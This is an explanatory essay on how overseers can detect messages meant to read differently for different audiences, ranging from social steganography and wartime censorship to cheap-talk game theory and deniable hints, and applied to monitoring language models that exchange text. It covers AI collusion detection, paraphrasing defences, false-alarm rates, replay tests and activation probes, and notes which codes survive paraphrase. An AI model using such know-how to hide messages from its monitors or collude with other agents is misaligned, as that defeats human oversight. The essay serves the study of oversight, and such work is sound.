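# Can an Overseer Detect Messages Written to Read Differently for Different Audiences?

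## What it means for a message to read differently

Some messages mean one thing to their intended reader and another to everybody else. Prisoners, politicians and company executives have all written them. Language models now exchange text with one another too, often while a person or a monitoring program checks it, and that has made an old question practical again: when can an overseer tell what such a message means to its intended reader, and what does the overseer need besides the text?

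The researcher danah boyd, writing on the Connected Learning Alliance's site (2010), describes Carmen, a 17-year-old who had just broken up with her boyfriend and wanted her friends, but not her mother, to know how she felt. Carmen considered posting some lyrics she had been listening to, but decided they were so gloomy that her mother would panic. She posted lines from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" instead. Her mother wrote that she seemed happy. Her closest friends knew that the song comes from a scene in a Monty Python film where the characters are about to die, and they immediately asked how she really was. Carmen had counted on this difference, since she knew, according to Knowledge at Wharton, that her Argentinian family would miss the reference. boyd calls this "social steganography", after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so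 that nobody notices it.

Carmen is the *sender*, her friends are the *intended receivers*, and her mother is the *overseer*, a third party who reads the message and wants to know what it conveys. An overseer can be a parent, a censor, a regulator or a piece of software, and may be the wrongdoer. CNN's *Woman calls 911 to report domestic violence allegation* (2019) describes a woman in Oregon, Ohio, who called 911 that November and ordered a pizza. She had to mislead the overseer, a man in the home who had allegedly just attacked her mother.

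### Noticing, decoding, proving and preventing

Carmen's mother did not *notice* that the post carried anything extra. An overseer can fail in other ways too. It may notice something odd but be unable to *decode* it, decode it but be unable to *prove* that the sender meant it, or do all three and still not *prevent* the message from having its effect. An overseer can also succeed at a later task without succeeding at the earlier ones.

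Wartime censors could block hidden messages without detecting them or even suspecting a particular letter. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson describes how US postal censors during the Second World War deleted the X's that lovers put on letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, and swapped loose stamps and blank paper for others. They also reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was, "is father dead or deceased?"

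The two words mean the same to anyone without a codebook, so the question exposed the correspondents. Before the reply, the censor had disrupted a code without noticing it. The reply made the code noticeable and gave the censor fair evidence that the exact word mattered, but the censor still could not decode "dead".

An overseer may understand a message's hidden meaning and still be unable to prove that the sender intended it. For example, a tenant might ask for repairs and get a note from the landlord remarking that plenty of people would love to have the flat. A housing officer who sees the note will recognise the threat and can put it into plain words. The officer can even make it less frightening by telling the tenant that the law forbids eviction for complaining. But the officer cannot easily show that the landlord was doing more than chatting about the market. The landlord has *deniability*,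 an innocent account that the evidence does not refute.

Prevention can also fail on its own. In London, the Metropolitan Police and the Mayor's office promote a scheme called Ask for Angela. A customer who feels unsafe in a bar asks for "Angela", and trained staff understand this as a request for help. Venues advertise the scheme on posters. A man who has read the poster will know what his date has asked and could prove it by pointing to the poster, but by then the staff may already be walking her to a taxi.

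Noticing differs slightly, because an overseer must suspect that a message has a hidden meaning before decoding it. An overseer who has everything needed for the later steps can still fail to notice. For example, a mother who knew the film by heart could miss the hidden meaning if she only skimmed the post.

### Where a second meaning comes from

The telegram's sender and recipient had presumably agreed beforehand what "dead" stood for, which gave them a *shared secret*. A shared secret can be a key, an instruction or a piece of common history, so long as the overseer lacks it. The link between word and meaning is arbitrary, so the overseer can't work it out from general knowledge.

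Carmen and her friends had agreed on nothing in advance. They relied on shared background knowledge, which is a weaker protection because an overseer can acquire it. Her mother could have watched the film. The pizza call relied on even less shared knowledge. The dispatcher, Tim TenEyck, first told the caller that she had the wrong number. When she replied, "No, you're not understanding," he inferred that a person who insists on ordering pizza from an emergency line probably cannot speak freely. He switched to yes-or-no questions, which she answered with remarks about the size of the pizza and the pepperoni. He had never had such a call before, and told CNN that it "is not a code that automatically means something". Earlier that year, PolitiFact had rejected a Facebook post that presented ordering pizza as an established way to call for help.

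The tenant, the landlord and the housing officer all understand the second meaning of the landlord's note. The landlord is protected only by the difficulty of proving that this meaning was intended. Codebreaking won't help an overseer with such a remark, because it isn't written in code.

### Conventions and equilibrium

When two parties use a code, it works because each follows it and expects the other to. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such arrangements in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis started from coordination problems. For example, two people want to have dinner together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's, as long as they both go to the same place. Either restaurant could become their habit, and once one does, neither person gains by going to the other restaurant alone. Game theorists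 call a set of strategies with that property an *equilibrium*. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both equilibria.

Lewis applied the same reasoning to signals. Suppose a woman is either fine or in trouble, and her friend, who cannot see which, must decide whether to phone. Both want the friend to phone only when there is trouble. The woman can send a message saying either that the weather is lovely or that it is dull. They might use "dull" for trouble and "lovely" for fine, or the reverse. Each pairing is an equilibrium, because if either person switched alone, the friend would phone at the wrong times. There is also an equilibrium in which the woman chooses her message without regard to how she is and the friend ignores it. Neither gains by changing alone, since the message would still not help the friend decide when to phone.

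This is awkward for an overseer because the same words, "The weather is dull", can be a call for help, an all-clear or a remark about the weather, depending on the arrangement. The three arrangements differ in their *convention*, the shared rule that links a form of words to a meaning, which exists in the habits of the two parties.

Lewis's own definition requires more than this. Everyone must follow the rule, expect the others to follow it, and prefer to follow it if they do. Another rule must have been available that would have worked as well. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Philosophers have criticized nearly every one of these conditions, including common knowledge. Hidden messages require only the core condition, that each side follows the rule because the other does.

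If one side stops following the code, the words go back to their ordinary meaning. In 2024 BBC researchers posed as couples on dates at 25 London venues that advertised Ask for Angela. Staff at 13 of them did not respond properly to the code word. One manager answered the question in its ordinary sense, insisting that nobody called Angela worked there.

### Wording codes and meaning codes

If someone rewords every message but keeps its sense, Carmen's lyric becomes "try to stay cheerful" and no longer refers to the film. She used a *wording code*, which depends on how something is said. The pizza order still works after rewording, because "could you send round a large pepperoni?" is just as strange a thing to ask an emergency dispatcher. It is a *meaning code*, which depends on what the sender chooses to say. The request for Angela also still works, as long as the new version keeps the name.

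The telegram censor broke a code that depended on exact wording by substituting a single synonym. A synonym would have been useless if the two correspondents had agreed that news of any death in the family meant that a ship had sailed. The censor would have had to hold the telegram back or falsify it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives an exact limit on what a meaning code can carry. An ideal paraphraser, which works only from the meaning of a message and never sees the secret, can pass on no more about the secret than the meaning itself contains. The information about the secret that survives paraphrasing is therefore at most the entropy of the meaning in that context, where entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a reader is beforehand about what the sender will say. If the sender was equally likely to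 make any of eight remarks, the limit is three bits (the base-2 logarithm of eight), enough to pick out one instruction from a list of eight. That is little information, but a sender who only has to convey yes or no needs just one bit. Real paraphrasers are also less than ideal, since they can leave some of the wording in place or damage the sense.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when coded messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is coded, and a monitor flags 90% of coded messages and 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 coded messages and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged messages would be coded.

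In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are coded (the *base rate*), *c* the share of coded messages that the monitor catches and *f* the share of innocent messages that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same monitor throughout, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Coded messages | Correct flags per 100,000 messages | False flags per 100,000 messages | Share of flags that are correct |
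|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

If 1 in 1,000 messages is coded, catching all of them would raise the share of flagged messages that are coded only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. So an overseer should care much more about false alarms than about misses, at least if a flag leads to an accusation. If a flag only leads to a closer look, the monitor still helps, because the overseer has to examine 1,089 messages instead of 100,000.

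A second check helps most when it uses information the first monitor didn't have. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 81 coded messages and about 10 innocent ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two monitors that read the same text will tend to misclassify messages with the same slang, in which case the second adds little.

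A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too optimistic. In a simulated market of AI sellers, Denamganaï asked a language model to judge from the sellers' messages whether they were colluding. When the model had every seller's messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody colluded, because the honest sellers talked openly about price floors. Given only one seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets, even though that seller's messages contained a code in 20 of them.

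### What an overseer can examine

The text of a message is the easiest evidence to obtain, and often the only evidence. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can mislead, because text with hidden content can look entirely normal and peculiar text from a language model can be a harmless by-product of its training.

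An overseer can learn a good deal more from a message by knowing the histories of the sender and receiver. TIME tells of a US soldier in North Africa who tried to tell his family he was in Tunis by addressing each letter to his mother with a different middle initial, so that the initials spelled the city's name. The letters arrived out of order, and the family wrote back that they could not find "Nutsi" on the map. A censor who saw one envelope would have had no reason to stop it, but a censor with a file of them would have seen that the mother's middle initial kept changing.

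The receiver's actions can also be evidence. People hide messages to get something done, so Anwar and colleagues argue that the hidden part must eventually show in what the receiver does, even when the text doesn't reveal it. Carmen's friends got in touch at once, and the telegram's recipient asked a senseless question. But such evidence usually has other possible explanations. The friends might have heard about the break-up at school and phoned anyway. To rule that out, Carmen's mother would have to know what they would have done if Carmen had posted something else, which she can't observe.

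An overseer can sometimes test how an AI receiver reads a message. If the system's operator has kept the receiver's input, the overseer can feed it in again with the message reworded and see whether the receiver acts differently. Denamganaï's version requires logged prompts and a copy of the model to run them on, but no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and no ability to decode anything. Anwar and colleagues list the conditions for tests of this sort. The overseer must be able to intercept the message and present it again, and the receiver must be able to respond without real-world consequences. The effect must also appear during the test, so an instruction to do something next month would go undetected.

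The last source of evidence is the model's internal activations. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to look for signs of collusion in them. However, an overseer may not have access to the activations of somebody else's system. Denamganaï also objects that such signals can be present without any receiver acting on them, so a probe may flag an exchange in which nobody colludes.

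## One speaker facing two audiences: a model from economics

A sender has no reason to hide a message if plain words would work as well. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a speaker can honestly tell two listeners the same thing, and when one listener's presence prevents the speaker from telling the other anything.

Suppose a fishing captain has found fish on one of two banks, east or west, and only she knows which. Her brother is about to take a second boat to one of the banks, and a fisheries inspector is about to choose one to patrol. Both men want to pick the bank with the fish, the inspector because the boats will be there. Both can hear the captain's radio. Her brother is the intended receiver and the inspector is the overseer.

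Her radio message is *cheap talk*. She loses nothing by sending it, it doesn't commit her to anything, and neither man can check it before he sails. She can say "east" whether or not it is true, and *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses this to distinguish cheap talk from hard evidence. A company's reported profits are not cheap talk, even though investors and tax officials both read them, because the company's tax bill depends directly on the figure.

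Let *v*₁ be what the captain gains if her brother picks the right bank instead of the wrong one when the fish are in the east, and *v*₂ what she gains if he does so when they are in the west. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be her corresponding gains from the inspector's choice. A negative number means she would rather the man picked the wrong bank. She gets 0 from a man who picks the wrong bank, and her total is the sum of what she gets from the two men. All three people know these numbers. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, so the captain has no reason to be honest today in order to be trusted tomorrow.

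In one possible outcome, the captain's words are unrelated to where the fish are, and both men ignore them. This is a *pooling* equilibrium, and it always exists because the captain gains nothing by changing her message if neither man responds to it. Each man then acts on what he already believed. If the fish are in the east with probability π, and the brother gains *x*₁ from being right in the east and *x*₂ from being right in the west, he sails east when π*x*₁ ≥ (1 − π)*x*₂. In a *separating* equilibrium, the captain's message reveals where the fish are, and the men act on it.

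### When the truth pays

We first assume that she calls her brother privately and that he believes whatever she says. If the fish are in the east, she gets *v*₁ for telling the truth and 0 for lying, so she is honest only if *v*₁ is at least 0. If they are in the west, she is honest only if *v*₂ is at least 0. Both conditions have to hold, because if *v*₂ were negative and *v*₁ positive, she would say "east" wherever the fish were, and her brother would learn nothing. Taking "east" to mean west wouldn't help him, because she would then always say "west". The same reasoning applies to a private call to the inspector, with *w*₁ and *w*₂.

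On the radio she has to tell both men the same thing. The truth now earns her *v*₁ + *w*₁ in the east and *v*₂ + *w*₂ in the west, while a lie sends both men to the wrong bank and earns her 0. So honest public talk requires

*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose helping her brother adds 3 to her payoff on either bank, and a visit from the inspector reduces it by 1 in the east and 2 in the west. Then *v* = (3, 3) and *w* = (−1, −2). She would never tell the inspector the truth in private. But over the radio, telling the truth gives her 3 − 1 = 2 in the east and 3 − 2 = 1 in the west, so she tells it, and the inspector learns where the fish are by listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*, because the brother's presence keeps her honest with the inspector.

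Now suppose the inspector raises the fines sharply, so that *w* = (−5, −5). The truth is then worth −2 to her on either bank, and she would rather send both boats the wrong way. Both men know this, so neither believes the radio, and her brother, whom she would have told the truth in private, has to guess. This is *subversion*. A loss of more than 3 on just one bank would also cause it. If *w*₂ alone were −4, she would say "east" every time. An overseer who raises the penalties can therefore learn less. Farrell and Gibbons's own examples are a referee who writes less honestly when the candidate will read the letter, and heads of state who would only posture if they had to negotiate in public.

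Public talk can also be honest when neither listener would have believed the sender alone, a case called *mutual discipline*. For example, suppose a firm tells its bank and a price regulator whether business is good or bad. When business is good, the firm gains 4 if the bank knows it but loses 1 if the regulator does, since the regulator will cut the firm's prices. When business is bad, the firm loses 1 if the bank knows it and gains 4 if the regulator does and grants relief. So *v* = (4, −1) for the bank and *w* = (−1, 4) for the regulator. The firm would always say business was good if it spoke only to the bank, and bad if it spoke only to the regulator. When it makes a single statement to both, the truth is worth 3 in either state and a lie is worth 0, so it tells the truth.

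In two further cases the second audience changes nothing. The table gives an example of all five.

| Case | *v* | *w* | Honest in private with intended receiver? | Honest in private with overseer? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, −2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subversion | (3, 3) | (−5, −5) | Yes | No | No |
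| Mutual discipline | (4, −1) | (−1, 4) | No | No | Yes |
| No communication | (−1, −1) | (−5, −5) | No | No | No |

If the sender would be honest with each listener in private, she will also be honest with both in public, because her gain from public honesty is the sum of her two private gains, neither of which is negative. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third state and found cases where the sender can convey some information to each listener in private but none to both in public. One example is an organiser with two possible sponsors who both like a project's aim but have opposite views on how to carry it out.

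### Saying nothing

A sender may not want to use a separating equilibrium even when one exists. The firm's numbers also fit a boss who has decided which of two employees, Ann or Bob, to promote. Keeping the promoted employee adds 4 to the boss's payoff, and losing the other subtracts 1. If the boss announces the decision, the employee who wasn't chosen leaves and the boss gets 4 − 1 = 3. But if Ann and Bob each think they have about an even chance of promotion and would stay for that chance, the boss can say nothing, keep both, and get 4.

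This works because Ann and Bob, when uninformed, act on opposite guesses, each staying as though the job were coming to them. Farrell and Gibbons prove that if uninformed listeners would instead act on the same guess, the sender always prefers the separating equilibrium, and they expect her to reach it. In the case with small fines, if both men were ignoring the captain's radio, she could point out that she has a reason to say "west" only if it is true, and they would have no good reply.

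### More than two states, and more than one channel

With only two states, a sender who doesn't randomise reveals everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) lets the sender reveal part of what she knows, which is a number between 0 and 1. For example, she could be a forecaster who knows the severity of a coming storm and wants two towns to prepare to exactly that level. Each town wants to prepare beyond that level by an amount *b*, called its bias. Every severity is equally likely, and losses grow with the square of the distance from the preferred level of preparation.

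A forecaster talking to an over-cautious town is tempted to understate the storm, and the town knows it. If the town's bias is 0, she can credibly give it the exact number. As the bias grows she can only give ranges, and once it reaches 1/4 she can't convey anything. When she talks to each town privately, only that town's bias matters. When she talks to both publicly, she acts as if she faced one town with their average bias, (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2. With biases of 0 and 1/2 the average is 1/4, so the over-cautious town's bias prevents her from informing either town in public, which is subversion again. With biases of −1/2 and 1/2 the average is 0, so she can publicly give the exact number to two towns that would not have believed her in private.

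She can sometimes do better by combining the two channels. Suppose the biases are 0 and 1/4. If she speaks only in private, she tells the unbiased town everything and the cautious town nothing, and her average payoff is −0.146. If she speaks only in public, she can say only whether the severity is above or below 0.75, and her average payoff is −0.135. Goltsman and Pavlov found a combination that gives −0.129, in which she announces publicly whether the severity is above about 0.73 and, if it is, privately tells the unbiased town the exact figure.

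The announcement stops her from telling one town the storm is severe and the other that it is mild. She also has to withhold the exact figure from the unbiased town when the storm is mild. If she always gave that town the exact figure, her announcement would matter only to the cautious town, and she would go back to understating the storm. An overseer who heard only the announcements would hear nothing false, but would miss all the detail about severe storms.

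Private messages can also help a sender who needs to persuade only some of her listeners. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that she can make a lie more credible by telling other people the truth. Suppose a politician needs two votes out of three, is competent with a probability of 40%, and will get the vote of anyone who thinks the chance is at least 50%. If she is competent, she tells all three voters so. If she is incompetent, she picks two voters at random, tells them she is competent, and tells the third the truth. A voter who hears "competent" can't tell whether he is being lied to. The chance that it is true is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), or exactly 50%, so she always wins. An overseer who read only one voter's message would see nothing wrong, but one who read all three would catch her whenever she lied.

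This depends on the third vote being worthless to her. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies a committee chair who needs a certain number of members to accept a project. Members occasionally vote at random, so an extra supporter always helps. In private, the chair would tell each member whatever was most likely to win them over, so they would learn only that she had proposed the project. She can therefore achieve with public messages anything she can achieve with private ones.

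### What people did in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the five cases on 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Receivers saw the message and chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, in which both receivers got the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so comparing them could show the effect of adding a second receiver. Roles and partners changed every round, and the students earned money for their points.

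If messages carry no information, they should match the coin half the time, and receivers should act on them half the time. In the table, receiver 1 shares the sender's interests under one-sided discipline and subversion, and receiver 2 is in the overseer's position. Each observed figure comes from 64 decisions.

| Case | Truthful messages, predicted | Truthful messages, observed | Receiver 1 acted on message | Receiver 2 acted on message |
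|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 100% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 100% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 50% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 50% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

The senders responded to the second audience. In the mutual discipline case, they told the truth 43% and 63% of the time in the two private games and 94% of the time in public. Across ten such comparisons between private and public talk, the senders' behaviour fitted the theory every time and the receivers' fitted it eight times.

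The most striking failure was in one-sided discipline, where the overseer should learn the truth from the message. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, yet receiver 2 did the opposite of what the message implied in 53 of 64 decisions. Battaglini and Makarov think these students looked only at their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other listener gave the sender a reason to tell the truth. The mistake became less common with practice. A real overseer might also discard accurate information because it comes from an adversary.

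Subversion was also less complete than the model predicts. Senders still told the truth 80% of the time, down from 97% when they spoke privately to the same kind of ally. Communication failed largely because the ally stopped acting on the messages. Some people may dislike lying. *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that some students were consistently truthful as senders and trusting as receivers.

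I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, ran a similar experiment and also found that public talk made senders more honest, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory".

### Why a sender might want two readings

Farrell and Gibbons assume that both listeners draw the same conclusion from a public message. When the captain says "east", either both men believe it or neither does. Their model can't represent Carmen's song lyric, because her mother and her friends drew different conclusions from the same words.

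Without that assumption, subversion gives the sender a motive to write such a message, though this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to talk privately to the listener she trusts. She can't do that if the overseer hears everything, but sending a message over the open radio that only her brother understands would have the same effect.

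The fishing example shows how much this is worth. Suppose the fish are in the east 60% of the time and that, without information, both men go east. With a code, her brother always finds the fish and the inspector always goes east. The captain's average payoffs are then:

| Inspector's fines | Best result with plain talk | With a code only her brother understands |
|---|---|---|
| Small, *w* = (−1, −2) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
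| Large, *w* = (−5, −5) | −1.2 | 0 |

She gains from the code in both cases. With small fines she can manage without it, and she will if setting it up and using it costs her more than 0.8. With large fines she will accept a cost of up to 1.2, because plain talk no longer gets her brother to the fish.

A code is useful only if the receiver would trust the sender in private. The firm in the mutual discipline example would gain nothing from sending its bank secret messages, because the bank would not believe them. An overseer therefore has most reason to suspect hidden messages between parties who share an interest that the overseer threatens.

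The brother's movements could also reveal the code. If he learns nothing from the radio, he should go east every time and be right on about 60% of trips. His chance of being right ten times in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An inspector who saw that happen would have good reason to think that the brother was getting information about the fish, though it might come from a sonar rather than the radio.

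## The veiled bribe: meaning that can be denied

The fishing captain needed a code because the inspector could hear her, but a sender who hints, as the landlord did to his tenant, doesn't need one. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains when hinting is the better choice, using the example of a driver who has run a red light. He would rather pay a bribe than the fine, but he doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and would take the money, or honest and would arrest him for offering it. The corrupt officer is the intended receiver and the honest one is the overseer, and the driver has to choose his words before he knows which one he is talking to.

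The driver can accept the ticket silently, offer $50 outright, or remark that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here. An honest officer and a corrupt one will both understand the remark, whereas part of the audience for a dog whistle misses its second meaning. The remark is also a meaning code, which means the hint doesn't depend on exact wording, so "couldn't we settle this now?" would work just as well.

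Suppose the bribe costs him 50, the ticket 100 and an arrest 1,000, and 30% of officers are corrupt. Suppose also that a corrupt officer always accepts a hinted bribe and an honest officer never arrests him for hinting.

| Driver's choice | Cost with a corrupt officer (30%) | Cost with an honest officer (70%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open offer | 50 | 1,000 | 715 |
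| Hint | 50 | 100 | 85 |

The hint is cheapest only because the two officers respond to it differently. If both acted on a remark with the same probability *p*, a hint would never be the best choice. The driver's average cost would be 100 + 615*p*, so he would do best to keep quiet. If fewer than about 5% of officers were honest, the cost would still depend on *p* but would fall as *p* rose, so he would do best to make the bluntest offer he could.

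In an example from Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010), a corrupt officer might take the money once he is 80% sure that the driver is offering it, while an honest one might need to be 99% sure before making an arrest. The driver should then choose words that leave an officer between 80% and 99% sure. Both officers may be equally convinced that they have heard a bribe, but the honest one is more cautious because some innocent drivers say the same things, and a failed arrest could bring a lawsuit.

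### How small a risk deters hinting

Suppose an honest officer arrests a hinting driver with probability *r*. An arrest costs the driver 900 more than a ticket, and 70% of officers are honest, so the hint costs 85 + 630*r* on average. Hinting costs less than silence only while *r* is below 15/630, or about 2.4%, so this driver would keep quiet if honest officers made arrests for just one hint in 41.

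The figure is so low because he has little to gain. The hint saves him 50 if the officer is corrupt, which is worth 15 on average, and it exposes him to a loss of 900. Other numbers give very different answers:

| Situation | Highest risk of arrest at which a hint still pays |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.4% |
| Arrest costs 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Corrupt officers accept only half of all hints | 1.2% |
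| 60% of officers are corrupt | 8.3% |
| Ticket costs 500 | 39% |

A driver facing a very large fine will therefore keep hinting even when the risk would silence most people. The third row shows how sting operations could discourage hints. A corrupt officer who fears that the driver is an investigator will turn down some hints, which gives the driver less reason to make them.

Honest officers would find it hard to maintain even a small risk of arrest. If the threat worked, bribers would stop using the phrase and only innocent drivers would still say it, perhaps to ask whether they could pay the fine on the spot. Every arrest would then be a mistake. A driver can also approach the bribe gradually and stop as soon as the officer looks unfriendly. Pinker and colleagues describe one who begins by mentioning the lovely morning, says he admires the police and asks about their benevolent fund before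 he suggests avoiding the paperwork.

Lee and Pinker tested whether people choose their words in this way. They asked students to imagine driving through a fictitious former Soviet republic and being stopped by police in eight counties. The counties differed in the share of honest officers and in the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest. For each county, the students divided 100 points among four wordings, ranging from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of fifty. They preferred vaguer wordings where more officers were honest and blunter ones where the ticket was expensive relative to the bribe. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to arrest them for a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it, as the model requires. The final analysis included only 23 students, who faced no real risk of arrest.

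Many students still gave points to the vaguer wordings even in counties where every officer was corrupt, which didn't fit because an open offer there would have carried no legal risk.

### Hints that fool nobody

People often hint even when speaking plainly carries no penalty and their meaning is clear. Few adults would take an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings literally. Ordinary politeness doesn't seem to explain such hints. In another of Lee and Pinker's experiments, 114 people chose the words a character would probably use. When he needed a favour, between 21% and 34% chose a hint, even if the favour was three hours of help from a near-stranger who outranked him. The share was 58% for a bribe, 86% for a threat and 91% for a sexual proposition.

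Pinker and colleagues think the speaker in such cases is protecting a relationship. They borrow the anthropologist Alan Fiske's idea that people deal with each other in a few distinct ways: through authority, free sharing or trading favours. A head waiter normally has authority over who sits where. A diner who offers him $20 for a table is treating him as a trading partner, which may offend an honest head waiter. The diner risks embarrassment where the driver risks arrest, so the same table of outcomes applies. If the diner says "I was hoping you might have a cancellation", he gets a table from a corrupt head waiter and only a long wait from an honest one.

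This still assumes that the diner doesn't know what kind of man he is dealing with. Lee and Pinker use common knowledge, Lewis's chain of each person knowing that the other knows, to explain hints whose meaning is not in doubt. Suppose a man invites a woman to see his etchings and she declines. She knows he was asking for sex, and he knows she turned him down. But she may wonder whether he thinks she took him literally, and he may wonder whether she thinks he missed the point of her refusal. They can go on as friends because neither is sure how much the other has understood. If he had asked her outright, neither could pretend afterwards that he hadn't.

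A hint may also help simply because it leaves some doubt, however small, about what the speaker meant. According to this theory, people treat certainty as a natural place to draw a line, so they give a speaker the benefit of the doubt when they are 99% sure of the meaning but not when they are 100% sure. A denial therefore only has to be possible, even if it isn't plausible.

To test these ideas, Lee and Pinker gave 31 Harvard students scenes containing a bribe, a threat and a sexual advance, each in four wordings. All but one student said that an officer would be 100% certain about an open offer of fifty dollars. For the suggestion to "take care of this here", the median answer was 99%. The answer sheet made this gap more likely, because it offered only seven options, including 99% ("virtually certain") and 100% ("absolutely certain").

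The students also judged how sure the officer would be that the driver knew the officer had understood, and so on for further levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Their certainty stayed close to 100% for the open offer and fell at each step for the hints. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since Lee and Pinker multiplied later answers by earlier ones, and the product of two probabilities can't exceed either. The steady result for the open offer is better evidence, because it shows the students had almost no doubt at any step.

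The students judged that a friend who heard about the man's remark later would be more certain of what he meant than the woman herself. Lee and Pinker had expected the friend to be less certain, because someone who wasn't there would lack the context. If the students were right, an overseer reading a transcript may understand a hint at least as well as the person who received it.

### Things that everybody knows and nobody may mention

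Common knowledge doesn't always force people to respond. A man's colleagues can all see the holes in his sweater, and he can see that they see them, yet nobody mentions them. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, the MIT philosopher Sam Berstler (2026) uses this example to introduce what she calls *non-acknowledgment norms*, social rules against bringing up something a group already knows. On her account, such a rule can protect a speaker even when nobody doubts what the speaker meant.

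Under a *two-tracking norm*, a group divides its talk into an official track, where everyone must be courteous, and an unofficial one, where people can be as nasty as they like so long as they are indirect. Lucy tells her rival Michael at a faculty meeting, "Of course, you wouldn't like this job candidate." She means that he is too narrow-minded to see the candidate's merits, and he knows it. But he can't say that she hurt him by calling him narrow-minded, because that would bring the insult onto the official track, where the rules require him to act as if it never happened. He can insult her back indirectly, and does so by remarking on her "deep appreciation for contemporary metaphysics", which is her own field.

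In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), Berstler compares this to the Cold War, where each side attacks the other in a way that signals it will go no further. She advises someone in Michael's position to get good at replying indirectly, because calling out the insult breaks the rule that keeps the quarrel small.

An *open secret*, by contrast, is something most of the group knows, but nobody may rely on it in dealing with the others or admit that there is anything to avoid. Suppose everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair. Mark asks at a meeting how the staff could get on better, and Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities. Mark can't call this a malicious rumour, or even unprofessional, because either reply would show that he understood the remark and therefore knew what everyone believed about him. The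 rule against acknowledging the affair, which normally protects Mark, also keeps him from objecting to Alejandro's remark.

Lee and Pinker would say that Alejandro is safe because the hint keeps his meaning from becoming common knowledge, while Berstler would say that he can be safe even if it is common knowledge. Testing these explanations against each other would be hard, because announcing to the office that everyone had understood the remark would both create common knowledge and break the rule of silence. Berstler offers no experiments. She argues that if groups have such rules, clever speakers have good reason to exploit them, so her case depends on how common the rules are.

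For an overseer, it matters which explanation is right. An investigator from outside the office can ask Alejandro what he meant, but may not know about the affair. Berstler notes that two-tracking also helps keep outsiders from learning the details of a quarrel. A dean listening to Lucy and Michael might learn little more than that they dislike each other.

### What deniability is

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker gains by hinting. Elisabeth Camp, whose account of insinuation Berstler discusses, describes a white estate agent showing a Black couple houses in an expensive suburb. The agent suggests they might be more comfortable in a nearby town, which is historically Black. The husband asks whether that is because they are Black, and she says that has nothing to do with it. He doesn't believe her, but he has no good way to challenge her denial.

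Camp's explanation is that a speaker usually does two things at once. She tries to change what the listener believes, and she commits herself to a claim that others can hold her to. Someone who insinuates does only the first. The estate agent suggested the idea to the husband without committing herself to it, so she can deny meaning it even if he is sure she did.

Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou deny that the husband is sure in the sense that matters. As Berstler presents their view, even a wildly implausible denial can prevent the listener from *knowing* what the speaker meant. They begin with the principle that a person may treat something as a reason for action only if he knows it. So if the husband doesn't know that the agent was steering him away because of his race, he isn't entitled to file a discrimination complaint, or even to resent her in private. The claim about resentment is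 hard to accept, since people seem entitled to resent wrongs they are almost certain they suffered.

Their final version drops the requirement of knowledge and defines deniability relative to a particular action. A speaker has deniability if, once she has denied the meaning, the listener isn't justified in treating that meaning as a reason for the action. After the driver's denial, the veiled bribe might not justify an arrest, but it might still justify having a second officer come over to listen.

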